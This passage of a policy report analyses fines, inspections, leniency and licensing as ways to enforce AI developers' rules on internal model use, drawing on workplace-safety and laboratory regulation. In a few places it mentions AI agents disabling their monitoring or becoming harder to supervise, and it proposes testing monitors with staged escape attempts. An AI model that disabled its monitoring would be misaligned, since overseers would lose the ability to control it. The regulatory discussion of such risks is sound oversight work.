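- It obeys the law only when obeying pays.

In Becker's model, if offenders dislike risk, raising the penalty by 10% deters them more than raising the probability of detection by 10%. If they enjoy risk, the reverse is true. People with experience of the courts commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which in the model implies that offenders enjoy risk.

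If offenders are risk-neutral, deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a government can save money by investigating rarely and fining heavily. This is tempting for an understaffed regulator. One drawback Becker mentions is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe, so a higher penalty can lower the probability of punishment.

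### The maximum fines

The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic took to earn each sum in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

| Law | Maximum fine | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | About 8 and 23 minutes |
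| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days, if based on current revenue |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Just over a second |

Both states' bills originally set higher maximum fines. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the concessions to the bill's opponents. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, with no higher fine for repeat violations (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

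Both laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court could impose much less than the maximum. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists a separate New York penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement. At that rate, a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue could stay off the state's register by paying $365,000 a year.

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, taking into account the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The same maximum fine applies to a company that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for these failures, but the article contains no such limit.

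### A breach worth $50 million

Suppose each of the 3,000 engineers who received an unreviewed model costs the company $10,000 a week, and the model makes them a fifth more productive. The early rollout is then worth $6 million a week, or roughly $50 million if it comes eight weeks before the committee would have approved it.

A single SB 53 fine cannot deter this breach, however likely detection is, because even a company certain to pay the full $1 million would be $49 million better off. The original $10 million maximum would not have deterred it either, although it could have deterred smaller breaches. If one in three breaches leads to a sanction, a $10 million fine deters breaches worth up to about $3.3 million to the company, and a $1 million fine deters those worth up to about $330,000.

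SB 53's $1 million fine is reasonably well suited to deterring missed filings. If preparing a quarterly summary costs $50,000 in staff time, the fine outweighs the saving once the probability of detection passes 5%, and the agency expecting the summary has a good chance of noticing that it is missing. The fine is far too small to deter skipped reviews, which are also much harder to detect.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, is much larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. A fine of that size would deter a breach worth $50 million to the developer if the chance of detection were at least about 2.5%.

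But Article 101 bases the maximum fine on turnover "in the preceding financial year", and Anthropic has grown so fast that the choice of year changes the result. If the phrase means the year before the Commission's decision, as a similar phrase does in EU competition law, the maximum for a fine imposed in December 2026 would depend on 2025 revenue, which was $4.585 billion according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. The maximum would then be about $138 million, and the probability of detection needed to deter the breach would rise to about 36%.

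A fine decided a month later would be based on 2026 revenue, which will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. The maximum fine would then be about $1.5 billion, and the detection probability required for deterrence would be about 3.3%. The Commission would therefore have good reason to wait until January.

These percentages also assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of the $2 billion, the required probability would be about 25%. Its record under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, suggests it might not impose the maximum. Christoph notes that none of the early cases against large platforms led to a fine in the first year, though he thinks the investigations alone made platforms take their duties more seriously.

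Political pressure may also restrain the Commission. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer that expects such threats to work will take the official maximum penalty less seriously.

### How courts count violations

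A fine "per violation" can be trivial or enormous depending on what a court counts. SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, does not explain how to count. The early rollout could produce at least three totals:

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum fine | Detection probability needed to deter a $50 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|
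| The skipped review | 1 | $1 million | No probability is enough |
| Each day before the review, for eight weeks | 56 | $56 million | About 89% |
| Each engineer given access | 3,000 | $3 billion | About 1.7% |

The first count seems most natural if the framework promises one review per model. A neighbouring California law on labelling AI-generated content expressly makes each day a separate violation, with a $5,000 penalty (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*). A developer's lawyers could argue that legislators knew how to write a daily penalty and chose not to include one in SB 53. The state could reply that a company breaks its promise again every day it uses the model without the review.

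The same problem arises in California's lawsuit over OpenAI's loss of control of its agents. According to Xinhua, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*), or about $400,000 every eight minutes.

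The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so it doesn't have to count incidents. In an earlier case, a California court fined a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary nearly $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of surgical mesh. The court found 275,195 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law, and set the fine at $1,250 for each, half the maximum (Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*).

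The company objected on appeal that the trial court had counted each deceptive conversation between a sales representative and a doctor as a violation, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*. The appeal court removed the penalties for conversations but upheld about $302 million. If California could show that misleading assurances about testing reached 100,000 of OpenAI's customers, a similar count at the full $2,500 for both defendants would bring the penalties to $500 million.

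### Sanctions other than fines

A court order can make a developer's next skipped review much easier to discover. A judge could require the developer to send the Attorney General its access logs and committee minutes every month, or to pay for an independent monitor with access to its systems. The judge could also punish disobedience as contempt of court. Such an order may be more valuable than any fine the state could win, although the state can get one only after proving a first breach.

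If a company that loses in court must return its profits from the breach (G) as well as pay the fine (F), the penalty deters when p × (F + G) > G. For the $50 million breach and a $1 million fine, the probability of detection would have to exceed about 98%, which is possible but unrealistic. If the company only had to return its profits, getting caught would leave it no worse off than before the breach, so the breach would still be worth trying.

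A court would also have to calculate the profit. Sales of a defective product appear in a company's accounts, but the benefit of an early internal rollout is the time it saves engineers and perhaps an earlier release, and the company's experts would dispute estimates of both.

A market ban can cost a developer more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from Europe, a complete ban there would cost it about $37 million in sales a day, so two days of lost sales would exceed the $50 million gain. But a ban has no effect on a model that was never on sale, and the Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a safe chatbot to punish misuse of a different model inside the company. Legislators could address this by letting developers sell any model only if they comply with the rules on internal use.

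Personal liability would penalise the person who decides to break a rule. Without it, a head of research may win a promotion for beating a rival while shareholders pay the fine. SB 53 penalises only the company, but a $1 million fine would matter a great deal to most individuals. In a June lawsuit over ChatGPT, Florida's Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit also names five OpenAI entities as defendants and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

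California's legislature approved stronger penalties for antitrust violations in the same year it passed SB 53. The antitrust bill, SB 763, provided for penalties of up to $1 million against individuals and allowed fines to exceed the usual limits, up to the loss a violation caused (Gibson Dunn's *California State Legislature Approves Increased Penalties for Antitrust Violations*). For AI developers, penalties against individuals would work only if the company could not reimburse its executives. A limit based on loss would do little about a skipped review that harmed nobody, so a limit based on the company's gain would suit internal use better.

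Reputation can matter even when the fine is small, which is why workplace-safety regulators use publicity. A proven breach might worry business customers who trust a developer with their data, or researchers deciding where to work. But customers may care less about a missed committee meeting than about a fault in the product they use, and a breach that stays secret doesn't affect reputation.

A government can also stop buying from a company. US federal agencies can exclude a contractor from new contracts, usually for up to three years, if its conduct shows a serious lack of business integrity. Exclusion avoids the weakness of a market ban because it applies to the company rather than to one model. But only a few companies make the most capable models, and an agency that depends on one of those companies may hesitate to exclude it.

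### Large fines and candour

The main objection to raising SB 53's maximum penalty is that very large fines give companies a reason to hide problems. According to Boone, California's lawsuit already cites OpenAI's own reports against it, including one from November in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Lawyers at other developers may advise against publishing similar findings.

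The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a company discovers that it skipped a review, and there is a 5% chance that anyone will find out if it keeps quiet. If the fine is $2 billion, reporting the breach costs $2 billion and keeping quiet costs $100 million on average, so the company saves $1.9 billion by keeping quiet. If the fine is $1 million, it saves only $950,000 on average, and it might well give that up to protect its relationship with the regulator.

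A leniency rule can keep the large fine and still reward companies for reporting their own breaches. In the $2 billion example, a company that reports itself should pay less than $100 million, the expected cost of staying silent. It should also pay more than the $50 million it gained, or it could profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. A fine of $75 million meets both conditions. This discount of about 96% would look far too generous in press coverage, but a company planning the breach would still expect to lose money whether it confessed or not.

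Reducing fines for developers that confess works only if the full fine is large. Under SB 53's $1 million maximum, the reduced fine would have to be below $50,000 to make confession worthwhile and above $50 million to remove the gain from the violation. No fine can do both. Small fines discourage developers less from being candid, but they also leave the state with little to offer in return.

None of the current rules has a proper leniency scheme. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention self-reporting, and neither does New York's (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*), though a court might treat a prompt report as evidence that a violation was less severe. Article 101 comes closest by requiring the Commission to take account of commitments a company has made, but those are promises about future conduct that a company can make without revealing a breach.

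Under a well-established scheme in EU competition law, the first cartel member to confess can avoid a fine entirely. This gives each member a strong reason to hurry, because any of the others could confess first. A developer acting alone has no partners to fear, but its employees could report it. If a rule offered a reduced fine for confessing but withdrew the offer once a whistleblower had contacted the state, managers would have to confess before an employee reported them.

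A promise of leniency from one authority may not bind the others. A developer that confessed to California could still face action from the Commission, other states' attorneys general and private plaintiffs, all of whom might use the confession against it. An agreement among public authorities to honour one another's leniency would remove part of that risk. Leniency also can't stop companies from responding to large fines by promising less in their frameworks. To prevent that, legislators would have to specify reviews that every framework must include.

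## Comparison with workplace safety enforcement

Workplace safety law, like the rules on internal AI use, governs what companies do on their own premises, where customers can't see it. Someone who buys a chair, for example, can't tell whether the factory's saws had guards. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has enforced workplace safety rules since 1971, and economists have studied whether its inspections work. Rules on internal AI use are too new for such studies.

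### How OSHA enforces its rules

Most of OSHA's rules are specific standards. On a construction site, for example, an employer must generally provide a guardrail, net or harness for anyone working six feet or more above a lower level. Where no standard applies, OSHA can rely on the general duty clause of its founding statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees. To prove a breach, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible measure would have reduced the hazard.

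OSHA cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause after a killer whale killed a trainer in Florida in 2010. No standard covered work with killer whales. In 2014, a federal appeals court upheld the citation, partly because SeaWorld's own safety procedures and incident reports showed that it recognised the danger. A similar clause for AI could cover risks that a developer left out of its framework, but it would give developers another reason not to write down their concerns.

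OSHA plans some inspections to target dangerous industries or particular hazards, and carries out others after accidents, complaints and tips. The law requires an inspection if an employee signs a complaint and OSHA finds reasonable grounds to believe it. OSHA must withhold the employee's name from the employer if the employee asks. Inspectors normally arrive unannounced, but an employer can insist on a warrant. They walk through the site, interview workers in private and read the injury log.

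Most employers with more than ten staff must keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid, and retain it for five years. They must also report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours.

If inspectors find a violation, OSHA has six months from the date it occurred to issue a citation, which sets a penalty and a deadline for fixing the problem. The employer then has 15 working days to contest the citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body. The commission's 2027 budget request would fund 51 staff to decide these disputes. Either side can challenge the commission's decision in a federal appeals court.

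### Inspectors, inspections and fines

OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* lists about 1,850 inspectors, including those employed by states that run their own programmes, for more than 8 million worksites. The number of federal inspectors has since fallen. *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says* (Esola, 2026) reports that OSHA had 629 inspectors at the end of September 2025, down from 812 a year earlier.

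Federal inspections have fallen too, from 34,696 in the 2024 fiscal year to 30,283 in 2025. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* projects 20,855 for 2026 and 22,040 for 2027. OSHA carried out 17,170 planned inspections in 2024, about half of the total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*. OSHA now expects them to make up only 20% to 30%. An employer therefore has less to fear if nobody gets hurt or complains, which would often be the case when an AI developer skipped a risk review.

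OSHA can fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer that misses the deadline for fixing a problem can owe another $16,550 a day.

The union federation AFL-CIO calculates that OSHA, at current staffing, could inspect each workplace only once every 191 years, a figure reported in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. If inspections were random and came at that rate, the expected fine for leaving a serious hazard in place would be at most about $87 a year, or about $870 if the violation was wilful. For an employer that considered only fines, a guardrail would rarely be worth buying. OSHA inspects dangerous workplaces far more often than that, but even there the expected fines are usually small.

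### Evidence from random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the study found no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

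The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they chose comparison workplaces by industry, region and number of employees. CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that grades research, rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason.

A larger federal trial that assigned inspections by lottery produced a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Inspections reduced injuries that kept people off work by about 4% over four years. The p-value was 0.07, so a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect.

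Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 per inspection over five years. OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery within the next three years anyway. The 4% figure is not adjusted for those inspections, which may explain part of the gap. The 2023 paper also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

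Fines this small probably don't explain these results by themselves. An inspector also tells managers about hazards they may not have noticed and sets a deadline for fixing them. If a state inspector found that 3,000 engineers were using a model before the safety committee had met, the most useful response might be an order to suspend access until the committee met, but SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to issue one.

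The studies support the limited conclusion that even imperfect inspection can change behaviour where inspectors can recognise a violation. They measure what happened at the workplaces inspectors visited. Levine cautions that his method can't measure how the threat of an inspection affects other workplaces.

### Evidence from press releases

Publicity may affect companies that no inspector visits. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Workplaces just below the cutoff are probably much like those just above it, except that only the latter get into the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity on other employers.

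After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections for the same improvement. A draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative figure of 40, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Even at the lower figure, a press release would take far less work than the inspections needed to match it. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared a press release more than a fine, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

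The improvement appeared only in areas where unions were strong. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association, is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and unions make those demands harder to ignore. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best of them have bargaining power because they can easily find another job. It is unknown whether they would use that power if their employer skipped a review.

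Frontier developers follow one another closely, so news of a penalty against one would reach all of them within a day. But OSHA's press releases described violations that inspectors had already found, and California's Attorney General can publicise a breach only with enough evidence to allege one.

### Injuries that employers don't report

OSHA's experience also shows how unreliable companies' own records can be. In the late 1980s, it fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled, according to Levine. Presumably much of the increase came from more complete records. An inspection can also make a company record more of its injuries and so appear less safe, which is why the California study used insurance claims instead of employers' logs.

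*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) compared the national survey of employers with other records in Michigan, including compensation claims, and estimated that the survey missed up to 68% of cases. Nationally, the AFL-CIO estimates that private-sector workers suffer 5 million to 7.5 million injuries and illnesses a year (Georgetown University), while employers reported about 2.6 million for 2023. In November 2026, Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* reported that the Labor Department's inspector general had again found employers' injury data missing.

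Part of the Michigan estimate came from a method that biologists use to count fish. The more two independent lists of cases overlap, the fewer cases are probably missing from both. An AI regulator could use the same method. Suppose a developer's incident log contains 40 incidents, an outside evaluator finds 30 in the same period, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, so the log is missing about 20. The real total is probably higher, because obvious incidents tend to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

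Bad records also lead inspectors to the wrong workplaces. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that when OSHA selects workplaces by injury rate alone, it visits many that comply fully and misses those that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused grave harm. Nearly every frontier developer would be among those whose hazards have not yet caused grave harm if its internal use were dangerous.

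### Rules for chemical plants

The laws on internal AI use are mainly about rare disasters, so OSHA's process safety management standard is a closer match than its rules on everyday injuries such as falls and cuts. OSHA adopted the standard in 1992, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. It applies to sites that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine.

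The standard leaves much of the engineering to the company, which writes its own procedures and must then follow them, as under SB 53. But it specifies steps that every company must take:

- Analyse the hazards of each process, and update the analysis at least every five years.
- Review the safety effects of any change to chemicals, equipment or procedures before making it, unless the change only replaces like with like.
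- Confirm that the required reviews are complete before starting up a new process.
- Begin investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so.
- Audit compliance at least every three years, certify that the audit took place and keep the last two reports.

If a similar rule applied to AI, an inspector could ask for the written review of the March rollout. If the company had none, that would prove the violation, and nobody would have to show that the model was dangerous. The rule on near misses would also cover more than SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. It could require a company to investigate an agent that disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, even if no harm followed.

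The standard has not prevented every disaster. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, found that OSHA had inspected the refinery after earlier deaths but had not made planned process safety inspections there a priority. BP had taken a falling injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe, but a low number of slips and falls is poor evidence about the risk of an explosion. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged its risk of catastrophe by how rarely its agents caused minor problems.

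OSHA's list of chemicals also has gaps. It did not include ammonium nitrate, which exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people.

Nobody can measure the effect of such rules on disasters as precisely as economists have measured the effect of inspections on ordinary injuries. A study comparing two equal groups of plants would need roughly 900 disasters in the uninspected group to distinguish a 9% reduction from chance. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk will never have that much data. It will have to judge its success by whether companies carry out the required steps, and rely on investigations of individual accidents to learn whether those steps were the right ones. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets*, the White House has proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants.

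### Which differences help and which hurt

| | Workplace safety | Internal AI use | Enforcing the AI rules is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | More than 8 million | Perhaps a dozen developers | Easier |
| Visibility of a violation | Often visible on a walk round the site | Mostly in logs and minutes | Harder |
| Standards | Mostly detailed and national | Mostly written by each developer | Harder |
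| Signs of failure | Injuries and deaths | Often none | Harder |
| Who is at risk | Mainly the workers | Mainly the public | Harder |
| Inspectors' expertise | Fairly easy to teach | Scarce for testing models | Harder, except for checking records |

The small number of AI developers is a large advantage for enforcement. OSHA's enforcement budget of $243 million came to about $8,000 per inspection in 2025. If inspecting an AI developer cost 100 times as much, visiting all twelve once a year would cost less than $10 million. Inspectors could also get to know each company well, which is impossible when a workplace may wait decades for a visit.

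The difference in visibility between breaches of workplace safety rules and breaches of rules on internal AI use is smaller than it looks. According to OSHA, its second most cited standard in the 2024 fiscal year was hazard communication, which requires employers to keep a written programme, label chemicals and train staff. Inspectors check much of this through documents and interviews, as they would have to do to detect a skipped review at an AI developer.

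Constant change in internal models does not rule out enforcement. Construction sites also change daily, and about half of OSHA's inspections take place on them. The fall protection rule works there because it applies at every moment, so an inspector needs to see only one unprotected worker to find a violation. A rule that no more than 200 employees may have access to an unreviewed model would work in the same way, unlike a rule that a company must reassess a model after "material" changes.

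The lack of agreed standards is a more serious problem. An inspector can measure a six-foot drop, but can't measure compliance with a framework that requires only "appropriate" oversight. One compromise, based on process safety rules, is that the law could specify when a review must happen and what record it must leave, while companies decide how to do it.

OSHA's reliance on workers to report hazards is probably the hardest part of its system to copy. Workers have a strong personal reason to report a missing machine guard, because they could lose a hand. OSHA responded to 30,887 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, slightly more than the inspections it carried out. Injured workers also file compensation claims, which create a record outside the employer's control. When an AI developer skips a review, most of the risk falls on people who have never heard of the model, while the employees who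 know about it may own shares that gain from a faster launch. Letting employees trigger an inspection with a signed complaint, as workplace safety law does, would at least assure a worried employee that someone would investigate.

Inspectors need less expertise if they start with simple checks. Few people outside the developers can judge whether a model could deceive its monitors, but anyone who can read a permission log can compare its dates with the date on a signed review. OSHA's inspectors already do similar work when they check training records against a staff list.

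## Comparison with laboratory licensing

A workplace safety inspector has to find a violation before the employer faces any penalty. Under licensing, the work is unlawful until the applicant shows they are fit to do it, so an authority can refuse permission without finding a breach. Anyone who starts without a licence breaks the law, even if the work is safe. By contrast, SB 53 lets a developer start using a new model without prior permission, and California has to prove afterwards that the developer broke a promise.

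A licence can cover premises, people or projects. Britain's law on animal experiments requires separate licences for the establishment, each researcher and each programme of work. The distinction matters because a well-run laboratory can still employ a careless researcher, or a careful one who proposes a dangerous experiment.

### Dangerous pathogens

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program licenses work with pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. It covers premises, people and projects:

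1. A laboratory applies with a list of the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the planned work.
2. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access.
3. Inspectors visit to confirm that the application is accurate.
4. The programme issues a certificate for the work described, which the laboratory must normally renew every three years.
5. The laboratory asks for approval before it adds a room, a pathogen or a new research aim. Some experiments, such as making certain pathogens resistant to a drug, need separate permission.
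6. It keeps an inventory and immediately reports any theft, loss or release, including a worker's exposure.

At the end of 2024, 230 organisations and 8,902 people had permission under the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme carried out 196 inspections that year, nearly one per organisation, and barred 18 people from access. Laboratories reported 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill, and nine losses, eight of which were due to record-keeping errors. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, which could reflect good compliance or a reluctance to use such severe sanctions. For 2025, it counted 164 final inspection reports, 88% of which met its target of 30 working days.

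No laboratory worker has died from regulated work since the programme began in 2003, and the programme knows of no resulting illness among the public. That record covers only the agents on the programme's list. Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died in 2009 after working with a weakened strain of plague that the rules excluded.

Laboratories that hold no listed agent don't have to register, however good their equipment. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked agencies how many high-containment laboratories the United States had, and none of the 12 that responded knew. In Britain, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify the regulator and get its consent or a licence before starting work.

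### Clinical laboratories

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) cover laboratories that test samples from patients. A federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS, not the law firm mentioned earlier), enforces them. The agency inspects only 17,297 of the 308,833 registered laboratories every two years (CMS, 2026), and private accreditation bodies check some of the others. Most laboratories do only simple tests and have a waiver that exempts them from routine inspections. CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023) puts the share with a waiver at 80%.

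CLIA shifts the burden less than the pathogen rules do, because a laboratory that does complex tests can begin once it has registered, before anyone inspects it. New York's disclosure statement for AI developers resembles this registration stage. A developer will get onto the state's list by filing a form, and no official will decide whether it is fit to run a frontier model.

CLIA also uses proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples and checks its results. The laboratory must handle them exactly as it handles patients' samples. CMS's *Top 10 Standard-Level Deficiencies*, which covers 2024, reports that 738 laboratories had not taken part successfully in these tests and 818 had failed to define or monitor conditions such as storage temperatures. Many of the sanctions in CMS's *CLIA Annual Laboratory Registry Overview* for 2025 followed failed proficiency tests.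 CMS typically limited the laboratory's certificate and often restored it within weeks or months.

An AI regulator could test a developer's monitoring in a similar way. It might hide 20 staged attempts to disable monitoring among 2,000 ordinary agent transcripts and require the developer to find at least 18. A developer that found only 14 would fail, and nobody would have to prove that a real agent had escaped. Developers might give a known test special attention, so the regulator would do better to plant the attempts in everyday traffic without warning. The test would not show whether a safety committee had met.

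A laboratory can lose its certificate just for refusing an inspection, as one in Florida did in 2025. Owners of laboratories that lose their certificates generally can't run another for two years. Since June 2025, CMS has released inspection findings within 14 days of the laboratory receiving them, according to MLO's *Recent CLIA updates* (2025). An AI regulator could publish a finding such as "no signed review on file for one internal model" without revealing any trade secret.

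Nuclear plants get much closer supervision than clinical laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at each operating plant, where they watch the control room, attend meetings and follow repairs every day. Even they can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid over several years. The number of frontier developers is closer to the number of nuclear plants than to the number of clinical laboratories, so placing inspectors inside AI companies would at least be affordable.

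### Texas A&M's unreported infections

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning a chamber used for spraying the bacteria into the air. Federal inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing, according to GAO. The researcher had no symptoms yet, so the inspectors had little chance of detecting the infection. A laboratory confirmed the infection in April, but the university did not report it to the CDC as the law required. A year later, a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project found the case by chance in documents it had obtained under Texas's freedom of information law.

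When inspectors returned with a reason to look, they soon found medical records showing that several other workers had raised antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university hadn't reported these results either. University officials later argued that an exposure counted only if the worker developed symptoms. The regulator disagreed and published guidance. A licence therefore doesn't prevent disputes over vague words, but it puts the regulator in a strong position to settle them.

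The CDC stopped all of Texas A&M's work with listed agents on 30 June 2007 and sent 18 investigators in July. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists unapproved experiments, three missing vials and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to listed agents. The university also kept poor records of what it had done to fix problems found in earlier inspections. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) alleges in *Select Agents and Toxins* that the university's responsible official had failed to make sure those problems were corrected. Routine inspections had thus found some faults, but there was not enough follow-up.

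The university had not told the regulator that it was spraying *Brucella* into the air, so inspectors had no reason to check whether staff were trained to do it. An AI developer could make the same kind of unapproved change by giving a licensed model a new tool.

The suspension seems to have hurt the university more than the prospect of a fine did. Earlier fines had mostly been between $12,000 and $50,000, and the university first proposed paying $10,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. By February 2008, the university's new president had offered $1 million so that work could resume sooner (CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008)).

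### Theranos

Theranos, a company once valued at $9 billion, claimed that its Edison machine could run blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Inspectors visited its laboratory in Newark, California, in December 2013 and cited several problems, which the company said it quickly addressed (Fortune, 2016). The inspectors did not expose the main problem, which was that the machine was unreliable.

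The Verge (2015) cites a newspaper report that staff in the part of Theranos's laboratory called "Normandy" had orders not to enter or leave during an inspection. The inspectors toured a room of conventional instruments and never saw the Edison machines. CMS confirmed to The Verge that it had not inspected Theranos's own technology. Theranos replied that the agency had not found that it improperly hid a laboratory.

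Insiders changed what inspectors looked for. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory associate, complained to CMS in September 2015. John Carreyrou, who exposed the company in the Wall Street Journal that October, said he could not have broken the story without Cheung and two other insiders (Dark Daily). CMS inspected the laboratory that autumn, both for routine recertification and in response to a complaint, according to its *Proposed Sanctions* (2016). This time the inspectors examined the Edison's quality-control records. They found five serious failures, one of which put patients in immediate jeopardy.

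The burden of proof then shifted to Theranos, so CMS didn't have to prove a new violation. It gave the company ten days to show that it had corrected the failures, and later extended the deadline. In March 2016 CMS rejected the company's answer, partly because some of the documents cited in it were missing. The company had also written that staff "may" use a certain kind of audit, without explaining how.

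In July, CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned its owners and operators from running any laboratory for at least two years (Theranos). Under a settlement in 2017, the company paid only $30,000 but agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years. The revocation came almost eight months after inspectors had finished their visits, and a frontier developer might replace the model under inspection in that time.

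### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with nearly 1,000 mice and many refrigerators and freezers. Its operators were connected to a company that sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests. The discovery became national news in the summer of 2023.

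CDC officials who visited that May found labels naming at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the parasite that causes malaria, but no evidence of a pathogen on the Select Agent list. In November, a House of Representatives committee criticised the CDC for refusing to test the samples and reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola". The authorities had destroyed the samples by then, so nobody can now establish whether the laboratory needed federal registration.

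No routine inspection could have found this laboratory, because inspectors visit only registered sites and it wasn't registered. Routine inspections would also miss a trading firm that trains a very large model for its own use and never tells the state.

### What routine inspections find and miss

In all three cases, people outside the licensing authority provided the decisive information. They were a watchdog group, former employees and a city official. But these cases are famous partly because inspectors missed something. Routine problems that inspectors find and laboratories correct get little attention, although CMS recorded 607 laboratories using expired or substandard supplies in 2024.

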